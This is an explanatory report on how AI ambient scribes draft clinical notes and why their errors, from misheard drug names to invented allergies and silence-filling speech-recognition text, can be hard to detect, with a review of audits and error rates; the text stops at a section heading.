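# Checking machine-written records when the errors are plausible

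## What are these records, and when is an error in them plausible?

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note from it. It is called "ambient" because it runs in the background of the visit, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a short guide from the audit agency of the US Congress. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The signed note becomes part of the patient's medical record, where other doctors, pharmacists and billing staff rely on it.

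Hospitals have taken up AI scribes quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates, from 2,203 hospitals' survey answers, that 73% of US hospitals used ambient documentation in 2025, more than used AI for any of the other 15 purposes in the survey. A hospital counts even if only a few of its doctors use a scribe, so the share of visits may be much lower. Of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% used a scribe in August 2025. Use seems to be higher among Australian GPs. Wisbey (2025) reported 40% in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024, though these figures come from a reader poll on a professional news site.

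### From the conversation to the signed note

Dictation software also turns speech into text, but the clinician composes that text. A doctor who dictates "no known allergies" has already decided that the sentence is true and belongs in the note, so the software only has to get the words right. An ambient scribe has to compose the note itself, working out what the visit established from questions, half-answers and small talk. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, point out that a scribe can therefore omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or fabricate them, and that evidence about older speech-recognition systems does not transfer directly to scribes.

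*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how speech becomes a transcript. A microphone, often the one in a phone, converts sound into an electrical signal. The device measures that signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Speech-recognition software then searches for words that fit the numbers, using both the sound and statistical patterns from earlier data. When people talk over each other or someone names an unusual drug, several word sequences may fit about equally well, and the transcript will contain one of them.

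The software also groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. A mistake here can change the meaning even if every word is correct, as when a clinician's question is recorded as the patient's statement. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study, clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, and one that included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had walked in to talk about another patient.

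Next, a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next, drafts the note using the transcript and instructions about the format. As the review *For the record* points out, unlike transcription, which requires fidelity to what people said, drafting requires judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

The language model usually works from the transcript, so a misheard word reaches it as ordinary text. Sometimes the model corrects the error. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five scribes on simulated visits and checked the transcripts and notes separately. Only about a fifth of transcript errors carried through to the notes. The researchers suggest that the model's training lets it compensate for some speech recognition errors, but they also found errors that the model introduced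 while drafting the notes. A model that fills in words from context will often restore the right word, but when it fails, it will tend to supply a wrong word that fits the sentence.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes a scribe at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, that is part of Epic, the hospital's electronic record system. After a visit, the phone uploads the audio, and a draft appears in the patient's file 15 to 60 seconds later. The scribe can also read that file, so if someone in the room says only "diuretic", the draft can give the drug and dose on record, furosemide 20 mg once daily.

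The clinician then edits the draft. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians change names, doses and details of tests, move text to the section where it belongs, break dense paragraphs into lists and delete passages about medication that are unrelated to their specialty. Whoever signs the edited text is responsible for all of it, including the sentences the software wrote.

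The audio and the transcript are the source, the material against which someone can check the note. (Where the scribe also reads the patient's file, a checker needs the file as well, since furosemide 20 mg will appear nowhere in the recording.)

### Omissions, commissions and the four audit classes

An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the note leaves out. A commission is content that the software added to the record or altered. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a patient who was allergic to prawns, but the scribe recorded the allergies as nil known. This is a commission because the record has an entry for allergies and the entry is false. If the scribe had left the entry blank, the error would have been an omission.

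Audits of scribes commonly use a finer scheme that sorts errors into four classes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents act out scripted visits in front of two commercial scribes and then look for errors in the drafts. Two reviewers assigned each error to a class. The examples in the table come from this study.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
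|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out key information | Findings from an ear examination, with no mention of which ear |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A drug for flare-ups, when the patient had not spoken of any recent flare-ups |
| Wrong output | The note gives an incorrect version of something | Contrast dye linked to the wrong test |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context | Long passages on steroid injections that did not matter to the visit |

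Additions and wrong outputs are both commissions. Auditors differ on whether to count misplaced text as an omission, because a fact under the wrong heading is in the note, but a doctor who looks under the right heading will not find it. The term "hallucination" does not correspond to a single category in this scheme. It means content in a transcript or note that nothing in the source supports, such as a name for a patient whose name is inaudible on the recording.

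Some errors fit none of the four classes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately withdrew it: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One of the notes read "Thumb spica applied". The scribe recorded the withdrawn proposal as the decision, but it did not invent the splint, because the clinician had mentioned it.

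### What a reader needs in order to see an error

Two errors of the same class can differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. At OLVG, Meijer and de Jong saw their scribe turn pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", the Dutch for plant care. Any reader of Dutch will notice that error, with or without medical training. In tests by Fox and colleagues, a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list in the draft gave nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody in the consultation had mentioned. Nifedipine is a real drug, spelled correctly, and it appears where a reader would expect a drug name. A careful reader might wonder why this patient takes it, but medication lists contain many drugs whose reasons are recorded in another note.

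The two cases differ in the information a reader needs to recognise the error. The text alone is enough for plant care, and also when a note contradicts itself, for instance when it records the thumb splint as applied but then lists a wrist brace in the plan.

Other errors are visible only to someone with general medical knowledge. Fox and colleagues found a recorded body temperature of 13.7°C, which is too low for a conscious patient, and a patient recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A receptionist might take Gemzar for a surname, but a cancer nurse would recognize the drug. The researchers also found notes of telephone consultations that listed physical examination findings, which a reader would recognize as errors if they knew the visit took place by phone. At OLVG, a cardiology note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about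 past cancer treatment. A doctor would see that a cardiologist does not normally give that advice.

Close reading and medical training aren't enough to catch the nifedipine error. It is a plausible error, meaning one that fits its context so well that only the source or a memory of the event can expose it. Fox and colleagues give several more examples. A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note said "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose and an ordinary instruction. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who later relied on that note could withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

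The nifedipine case does not seem to be isolated. CP24 (2026) reported that when Ontario's auditor general had scribes tested on sample conversations, most of the scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

Whether medical knowledge exposes an error or leaves it plausible depends on the reader and the setting. A pharmacist with the patient's dispensing history open might well question the nifedipine. The OLVG scribe also turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". That is absurd in a cardiology clinic, but a psychiatrist might read it as a clumsy remark about mood.

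Errors are more plausible when a language model drafts the record. People proofreading an unfamiliar text rely on cues such as misspellings, broken sentences and missing words, and the drafting step removes most of these. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, four of which produced transcripts with frequent slips such as repeated or missing words. The evaluators still rated the notes from all six as good or excellent, and two of those four were rated excellent. All six products had dropped words or content somewhere. A reader of the raw transcript would at least see where the speech recognition had performed poorly.

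Scribes also fill gaps with invented details. A typist who cannot make out a name can leave a blank, so the next reader knows to find out. The patient's name in the "Gemzar" note was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe supplied one. Fox and colleagues saw a gap filled this way in every invented identity they verified, though they did not count how often the scribes marked something as unknown instead. Another patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note recorded it as "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Such precision normally suggests that somebody took care. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to overlook these errors easily, which is a reasonable inference from the form of the errors, but they did not test it on clinicians.

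An omission gives the reader even fewer clues. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, define it as information established in the encounter that the note fails to record. In one of their group's test consultations, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice that follows from that diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself. A reader could check each sentence about that advice and find nothing to correct.

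Biro and colleagues argue that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to identify, because finding one requires recalling the visit, while an addition or a wrong output only has to be recognised on the page. This distinction is broadly right but a little too neat. Some omissions are noticeable on the page, as when a note about an ear doesn't say which side, which anyone who knows how doctors document ears will notice. And some wrong outputs also require recall, since a reader can't recognise nifedipine as an error without remembering the ibuprofen.

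### Who is checking

How much of this a reviewer can catch depends on what the reviewer has besides the note.

A clinician may remember things from a visit that the microphone did not pick up, such as a gesture, a rash they saw but did not describe, or reasoning they did not say aloud. Kuhn lists these among the things a scribe cannot capture, and comparing the note with the recording will not recover them. Many checks of scribe quality also rely on the clinician's memory. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians judged drafts from their own clinic visits and reported accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and biased language. If a physician had forgotten a detail, its absence from the draft would probably not show up in the results. Biro and colleagues expect recall to be especially difficult when clinicians leave their notes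 until they have seen several more patients.

A reviewer who has the source, such as an auditor with the transcript, can check the note without relying on memory. The reviewer looks in the transcript for the basis of each statement in the note, then looks in the note for each fact in the transcript. This exposes the nifedipine error immediately, but it works only if someone has kept the source. OLVG deletes its recordings one week after the scribe produces the note, and GAO warns that some tools may store neither recordings nor transcripts. A faithful note can also repeat a mistake that someone made during the visit. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study with simulated visits, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into their notes. A reviewer who does not speak the patient's language could compare such a note with the recording and find that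 they agree.

A later reader, such as an emergency doctor who sees the patient next month or a specialist who countersigns the note of a junior colleague's visit, has only the note. They can catch errors like plant care and the temperature of 13.7°C. But they can't detect the halved paracetamol dose by reading carefully, only by finding another document that gives a different dose. Meijer and de Jong write that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan. They found this habit unsafe with AI drafts, where someone has to read every line. Reading every line works while the doctor still remembers the patient. A few weeks later, the recording is gone and the visit is half forgotten, so the cardiologist who signed the note can check it little better than a stranger can.

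## How does speech recognition write words that nobody said?

Some errors in a draft note are in the transcript before the language model starts writing. The speech recogniser can mistake one word for another, as a human typist can. Many recognisers can also write whole phrases when nobody is speaking.

### One word at a time

Whisper, a free speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, shows how this happens. Its encoder converts audio, up to 30 seconds at a time, into numbers that describe the sound. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on both the sound and the words already in the transcript, and usually adds the most probable one.

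When speech is clear, the decoder chooses words mostly by their sound. Suppose a patient says "for my diabetes I take gliclazide" and a door slams over the last word. The remaining sound fits many words, so the decoder relies more on the earlier part of the sentence, which fits only a few, mostly names of diabetes drugs. It may well write "metformin", the best known of those drugs.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. When the sound carries little information, the decoder relies mostly on what it has learned about text. Silence is especially difficult because there is no word for it, so the decoder can leave it blank only by scoring a special end marker above every word. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3, one of the largest versions, on 42 clips of room noise without speech, and it wrote words on 26 of them.

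The model's internal state does contain the information it needs to stop. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the decoder's internal state to separate speech from non-speech almost perfectly. The end marker also scored higher on clips without speech, but often not high enough to beat the best-scoring word. In a test of a small Whisper model, retraining the end marker to score higher cut the share of non-speech clips with invented words from 92% to 3%, but the model then returned nothing for 8% of clips with clear speech, 39% with accented speech and 43% with noisy speech. In a clinic, this fix would replace hallucinations with omissions, and patients with accents would have the most speech left out.

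Zolkepli got a better result by training Whisper on both audio without speech and recordings in which someone really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and correctly transcribed more of the phrases that people had spoken. But it still wrote words 48% of the time on real recordings without voices.

Older systems, which combined a model of speech sounds with a separate model of word order, made different mistakes. A typical one was a real word that sounded like the right one. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can usually work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

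Some recognisers tie their text more closely to the sound than Whisper does. One design, CTC, labels each short slice of audio with a letter, a piece of a word or a blank, so silence produces blanks. Another, the transducer, also works through the audio in slices. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 recognisers on 630 clips without speech. The eight built like Whisper produced text for 74% to nearly 100% of the clips, the five CTC models for 11% to 61%, and the two transducers for 2% and 25%.

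These figures count any clip with even one stray letter, so they don't show how convincing the text was. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*. They disabled the last stage of the encoder in a CTC model and in a transducer, then judged 354 of the resulting outputs. All were garbled or repetitive, and none were fluent inventions. Readers can at least tell that something went wrong when text is garbled, though a model may fail differently in a noisy room than when it is deliberately damaged.

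### What the word error rate counts

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. Someone first writes down what the speakers actually said. Software then compares this reference with the transcript and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It divides the total by N, the number of words in the reference:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

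Suppose a doctor says "no history of chest pain" and the transcript reads "history of chest pain". One of the five words is missing, so the word error rate for the phrase is 1/5, or 20%. In a 1,000-word conversation with no other errors, the rate is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. That would be an excellent score, and a missing "um" would raise the error rate by the same amount, but the transcript now means the opposite of what the doctor said.

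Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a transcript with a low rate can still contain a dangerous error. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) says a transcript can be "95% correct and still swap one drug for another". A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the errors are dangerous, either. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 things patients had said with what commercial recognisers wrote. The sample was chosen to include bad transcriptions and had an average word error rate of 51%, but the clinicians judged that most of the errors would not have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate only weakly separated the harmless errors from the serious ones.

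One remedy is to count only the errors in medical terms. Behling does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. In a test on recorded breast cancer team meetings, *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) found that changes which improved overall accuracy did not consistently preserve clinical terms. But a list like Behling's would presumably still miss the error in the chest pain example, because "no" is not a medical term.

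The rate also depends on how the evaluators clean up the text before counting. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Whisper scored better than Amazon's service when the researchers left in filler words and repetitions, but worse when they removed them.

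Word error rate can also miss invented text. It divides the number of errors by N, the number of words spoken, so it is undefined when nobody speaks. The usual tests consist of recorded sentences with little silence, so a recogniser can score well on them and still produce text from noise. Borodin and colleagues measured word error rates of 2.0% for Whisper large-v3 and 2.1% for a CTC model on the same set of English sentences read aloud. On their clips without speech, Whisper wrote text 77% of the time and the CTC model 11%.

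Word error rate can show which of two recognisers got more words right on the same recordings, but not whether the wrong words mattered or whether an inserted phrase had any basis in the sound. It also doesn't count mistakes about who was speaking.

### The 2024 Whisper study

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, looked for invented text in transcripts of recorded interviews with people with aphasia and with a control group. The interviews were cut into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, which the researchers ran through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they used software to pick out segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had spoken. They then checked these segments by hand.

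The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because their search would have missed any invented text that was the same both times. They judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful. Some of these added violence, others made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and others web addresses or phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" When one speaker described falling ill with a virus, Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

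Whisper added words that nobody said in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the gap. On average, segments from speakers with aphasia had no voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group. Made-up text was more common in segments with a larger share of time without voice, even after the researchers controlled for aphasia, age, sex and other characteristics. A medical visit also has long stretches without speech, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest, but the study did not test such recordings.

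When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. They found none when they ran the same segments through services from five other companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had chosen the segments because Whisper had failed on them. Mei and colleagues, who include the same researchers, later checked a wider set of transcripts from October 2023 and again found invented text only in Whisper's.

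The finding mattered for medicine because at least one scribe company, Nabla, had built its product on Whisper. Mei and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that the product had transcribed more than 7 million visits.

### Newer recognisers

More recent tests have found invented text in other companies' recognisers too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 short clips from companies' earnings calls and mark any text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers tested produced some, including three from Nvidia. One of the three, Parakeet, is a transducer, so transducers can still invent text when speech is difficult, despite their good record on clips without speech.

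Two papers tested speech recognisers built around large language models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested them on noise files that should have produced no text. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) used standard collections of recorded speech. The table compares their results with the others.

| Audio | Recognisers | Share of clips with invented text | Source |
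|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise, no speech | Whisper large-v3 | 62% | Zolkepli |
| Noise files, no speech | Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR, Seed-ASR | 25–29% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Difficult clips from earnings calls | Seven, including Whisper and Parakeet | 21–44% | Barański and colleagues |
| Interview sentences | Whisper in 2023 | 1.4% | Koenecke and colleagues |
| Standard English test recordings | Four built around language models | 0.014% | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* |

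The kind of audio seems to explain much of this spread. Recognisers from the Qwen3-ASR family appear in both the 25–29% row and the 0.014% row. Barański and colleagues chose the clips that the recognisers disagreed on most, so their rates are far above what a user would normally see. The studies also use different definitions.

Zolkepli searched different collections of recordings for clips where the recogniser repeated itself many times or wrote words when a separate detector found no speech. Such clips made up 0.01% of carefully selected read speech, 2.9% of meetings recorded with distant microphones and 55% of noisy YouTube clips. Recordings from a phone on a doctor's desk are probably most like the meetings. But none of these studies measured invented text in medical visits, so the rate there is unknown.

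The inventions are often short and ordinary. In the earnings calls, the ten phrases that each recogniser invented most often made up 55% of its inventions on average, and they included "okay", "thank you" and "yeah". An extra "yeah" does little damage in an earnings call, but after a doctor asks "Any chest pain?", it would add a symptom to the record.

### Whose speech, and which words?

Errors of every kind are more common for some speakers than for others. In the test of six services by Mei and colleagues, word error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for the control group. Rates varied widely by type of aphasia, from about 12% for people with anomic aphasia, who speak fluently but struggle to find words, to about 31% for the 12 people with global aphasia, the most severe form. African American speakers had rates about 5 points higher than white speakers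 after the researchers allowed for aphasia, age, education, background noise and other factors. The transcripts date from 2023, and current services may do better. Kuhn cites more recent work that found home health visits were transcribed less accurately for Black patients than for white patients.

Error rates also vary by language. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 in 58 languages and counted errors by character, since some languages do not put spaces between words. The error rate was below 15% in 35 languages and higher in the other 23. On everyday Malaysian speech, where people often switch languages within a sentence, the model's word error rate was 32%, compared with 3.5% on English audiobooks. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, recognisers invented text more than 20 times as often in recordings that mixed languages as in English ones, though still in fewer than 1 in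 200. Few medical tests exist in languages other than English. Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, tested 29 recognisers on simulated German consultations because they found no adequate tests that covered dialects and accents.

Drug names are hard to transcribe because many are rare and sound alike. *MedAstra* (2026) reports that ordinary transcripts had 72% of the medical terms right on the MedSpeak-Confusion test set, but only 59% of the rare ones. The test set's name suggests that it contains easily confused terms, so transcripts of routine visits would probably be more accurate.

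*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test for scribes because it follows errors from the sound to the record. The researchers added background noise to 272 simulated visits, using either sounds from offices, cafeterias and traffic or recordings of other people talking. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version, and a language model with fixed settings turned the transcript into a structured medical record. A second language model then compared the record with a physician-checked list of facts. The researchers called a record unsafe if it contained at least one high-risk error.

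With the original audio, 13.6% of the records were unsafe. Mild steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, to about 17%, but doubled the share of unsafe records to 27.2%. With speech in the background, even at its lowest level, 67% of the records were unsafe. Background speech also raised the share of visits in which the transcript reversed at least one finding, for example by turning "no fever" into "fever", from 19% to 35%.

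The percentages depend on the grading model and on artificially mixed noise, so they do not predict how many notes in a real clinic are unsafe. The comparison is more reliable because the conversations and the drafting model stayed the same and only the sound changed. It suggests that a hospital could move a scribe from a quiet office to a room with a humming ventilator and get considerably worse records with almost no change in word error rate.

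### From the transcript into the note

Whether a recognition error is later corrected depends on how well it fits the text around it. A language model can easily turn "orchestra violence" back into "orchestra violins", and in the five-scribe test described earlier, most transcript errors never reached the notes. However, in *MedAstra*'s comparison, an existing correction method that raised accuracy on medical terms from 72% to 82% still left more than a quarter of the rare terms wrong.

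The drafting model has far fewer clues to an error when the error makes sense. Jiang and colleagues give several examples from their noisy recordings. One patient had been in intense pain for "the last two hours", but the transcript read "the last two days". Another could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the transcript read three or four steps. A third said "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript omitted the "don't". Nothing in the first two transcribed sentences looks wrong, and a model correcting the grammar of the third could easily write that the patient has the rash.

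Barański and colleagues tested whether invented text can be identified by how unlikely its wording is. They scored each transcript with GPT-2, an early language model, and the method reached at most 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A newer model might do better, particularly with a whole conversation to compare, but the result fits the way these errors arise. A decoder that fills gaps with likely words produces text that another language model also tends to rate as likely. Some recognisers also compute a confidence score for each word, but a drafting model that receives only the words cannot use it.

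The drafting model can also build on an error. In another noisy recording, a patient talked about an aching ankle, and the transcript added: "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Jiang and colleagues warn that additions like these put unsupported symptoms and drugs into the record and can make the case look more urgent. Since metformin is a diabetes drug, a drafting model could then add diabetes to the patient's history. The diagnosis and the prescription would each make the other look plausible, although the patient had mentioned neither.

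A finished note rarely shows which stage caused an error. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. The recogniser may have missed the word, or the drafting model may have left it out of an accurate transcript.

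Comparing the note with the transcript will reveal a word that the drafting model dropped. If the speech recogniser dropped it, the note and the transcript agree, so the checker has to listen to the recording.

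## How often are AI-written clinical notes wrong, and why do audits disagree?

Published error rates for AI-written medical text vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of AI summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations alone. Much of the spread comes from how strictly auditors define an error and what they divide the number of errors by, though some tools are also more accurate than others.

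### Audits by human reviewers

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes in a paper submitted in August 2024, so the products are at least that old. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. For each product, two residents each read every script aloud with a researcher playing the patient, which produced 44 drafts. The residents found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 of the 44 drafts (70%) contained at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often misplaced text or included irrelevant details.

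The scripts were probably easier to transcribe than real visits because a senior physician had edited them for clarity. The researchers did not report how serious the errors were, so a missing "left" or "right" in an ear examination counts as much as a wrong drug would.

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, the test of five scribes mentioned earlier, used recordings of 14 simulated visits. The graders had a list of key elements for each visit and classed each error in the note as an omission, a commission or a partly correct entry. Fox and colleagues, who compare earlier audits with their own, give the error rate as 26.3% of note elements, with omissions making up 76.3% of the errors. Graders working from a list of expected facts will find most of the missing ones but can more easily overlook an invented detail that is not on the list, so this method may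 overstate the share of errors that are omissions.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to draft 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). If nobody had corrected them, 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product drafts clinical notes.

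Those two percentages combine 18 experiments, each of which produced 25 notes. The team varied the instructions it gave the model for the same kind of task. With one set of instructions, the notes had 61 major omissions, and after several revisions to the instructions they had none. In another experiment, the model had to list the facts in the transcript and then write the note from that list. These notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 when the model followed a structured set of instructions and wrote the note directly. A scribe company could therefore change its product's error rate a great deal by rewriting the instructions, without changing the underlying model.

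*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* is the only one of these audits to use real visits. It comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered to try the scribe used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, all from their own visits. They reported omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion was something said during the visit that did not belong in the note or that the scribe attributed to the wrong person.

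In 19 notes (5.3%), the physicians found an error they thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another mistakenly listed a patient as having diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

These rates are probably too low. The physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Most assessed fewer notes than the organisers had asked for, so the sample may also favour notes from less busy days. On the other hand, the physicians knew what they had wanted the note to contain, which an outside auditor has to guess.

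*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, reports only survey data on accuracy. Clinicians said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". That is consistent with the Davis result, but a survey can't count errors clinicians missed.

### The August 2026 census

Fox and colleagues ran a much larger audit of commercial scribes, which they call a census. They gave three products the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and put details that scribes tend to get wrong into 30 of them. One product, Scribe A, wrote two versions of each note, so the audit covered 565 notes. About a fifth of the notes dated from June 2026 and the rest from August.

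Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched for errors by comparing each note with its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a statement attributed to the wrong person, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It found 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidates. A candidate counted as an error if both upheld it. If they disagreed, a third model decided. The panel upheld 618 candidates, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

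The 618 findings include many repeats, because several passes could report the same mistake. The researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Repeats do not affect the 31.3% figure, because a note with errors counts once no matter how many it has.

Some of the errors might not have happened if the scribes had been able to read the patient's file. None of the three products could, and they often made up a name or a sex, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. When these two kinds of error are excluded, 24.8% of the notes still contained an error. That figure is only a rough guide to the error rate of a scribe with access to the file, since access might also prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

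The table shows five of the largest groups and one small group that fits none of the usual error classes.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, and the note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
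| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The gastroenteritis case described earlier |
| Examination written up from a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | A rash appeared under physical examination, although the clinician had only heard about it by telephone |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that reception still had to arrange appeared as performed |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The thumb splint case described earlier |

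Some notes contained an invented allergy or drug, as in the aspirin and nifedipine cases described earlier, and others left out what the patient had said about allergies or medicines. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies, got an answer and prescribed a drug. The note contained the prescription but nothing about allergies, so a later reader could not tell whether anyone had asked.

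In the telephone call about the rash, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still presented the rash as something a clinician had observed. A doctor who reads the note later will probably trust a clinician's observation more than a patient's own description. The researchers could not work out how common this error is, because the collections do not reliably show which other consultations were remote.

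Recording a plan as a completed action can also affect what the next doctor does. A doctor who reads that the ECG was already done may not order one. In another consultation, the clinician and patient discussed which of two antibiotics to use, and the note listed both as prescribed.

All 53 missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, across both of its note formats, so they may reflect how that product lays out its notes rather than a weakness of scribes in general. The 11 findings about the splint came from a single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that scribes can make this mistake but not how often they do.

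Two clinicians checked a small part of the results. One, a physician on the research team, upheld 20 of 21 findings without knowing which candidates the panel had accepted, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. This suggests few of the 618 findings are false alarms. But the two also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the panel rejected many real errors, or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

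The census probably misses errors for other reasons too. It could not count an error that none of the twelve passes proposed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first model discarded as unimportant.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43% of notes from the British recordings, 28% from the American visits and 17% from the consultations the researchers had written. Real visits are longer and messier than any of these, so the rate in a clinic could well be higher. The census covers only English-language primary care and outpatient visits, and no real patients took part.

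Scribe A had errors in 21% of its notes, compared with 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C. These rates don't rank the products fairly, because Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two worked from recordings, so only they could make speech-recognition errors.

The researchers work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and would benefit if hospitals concluded that scribes need more evaluation. They did not use any of its products in the census, and they published their findings and the instructions they gave the models, so others can repeat the method. Nobody else can check the figures for each product, however, because the researchers did not name the scribes or publish the notes.

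### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

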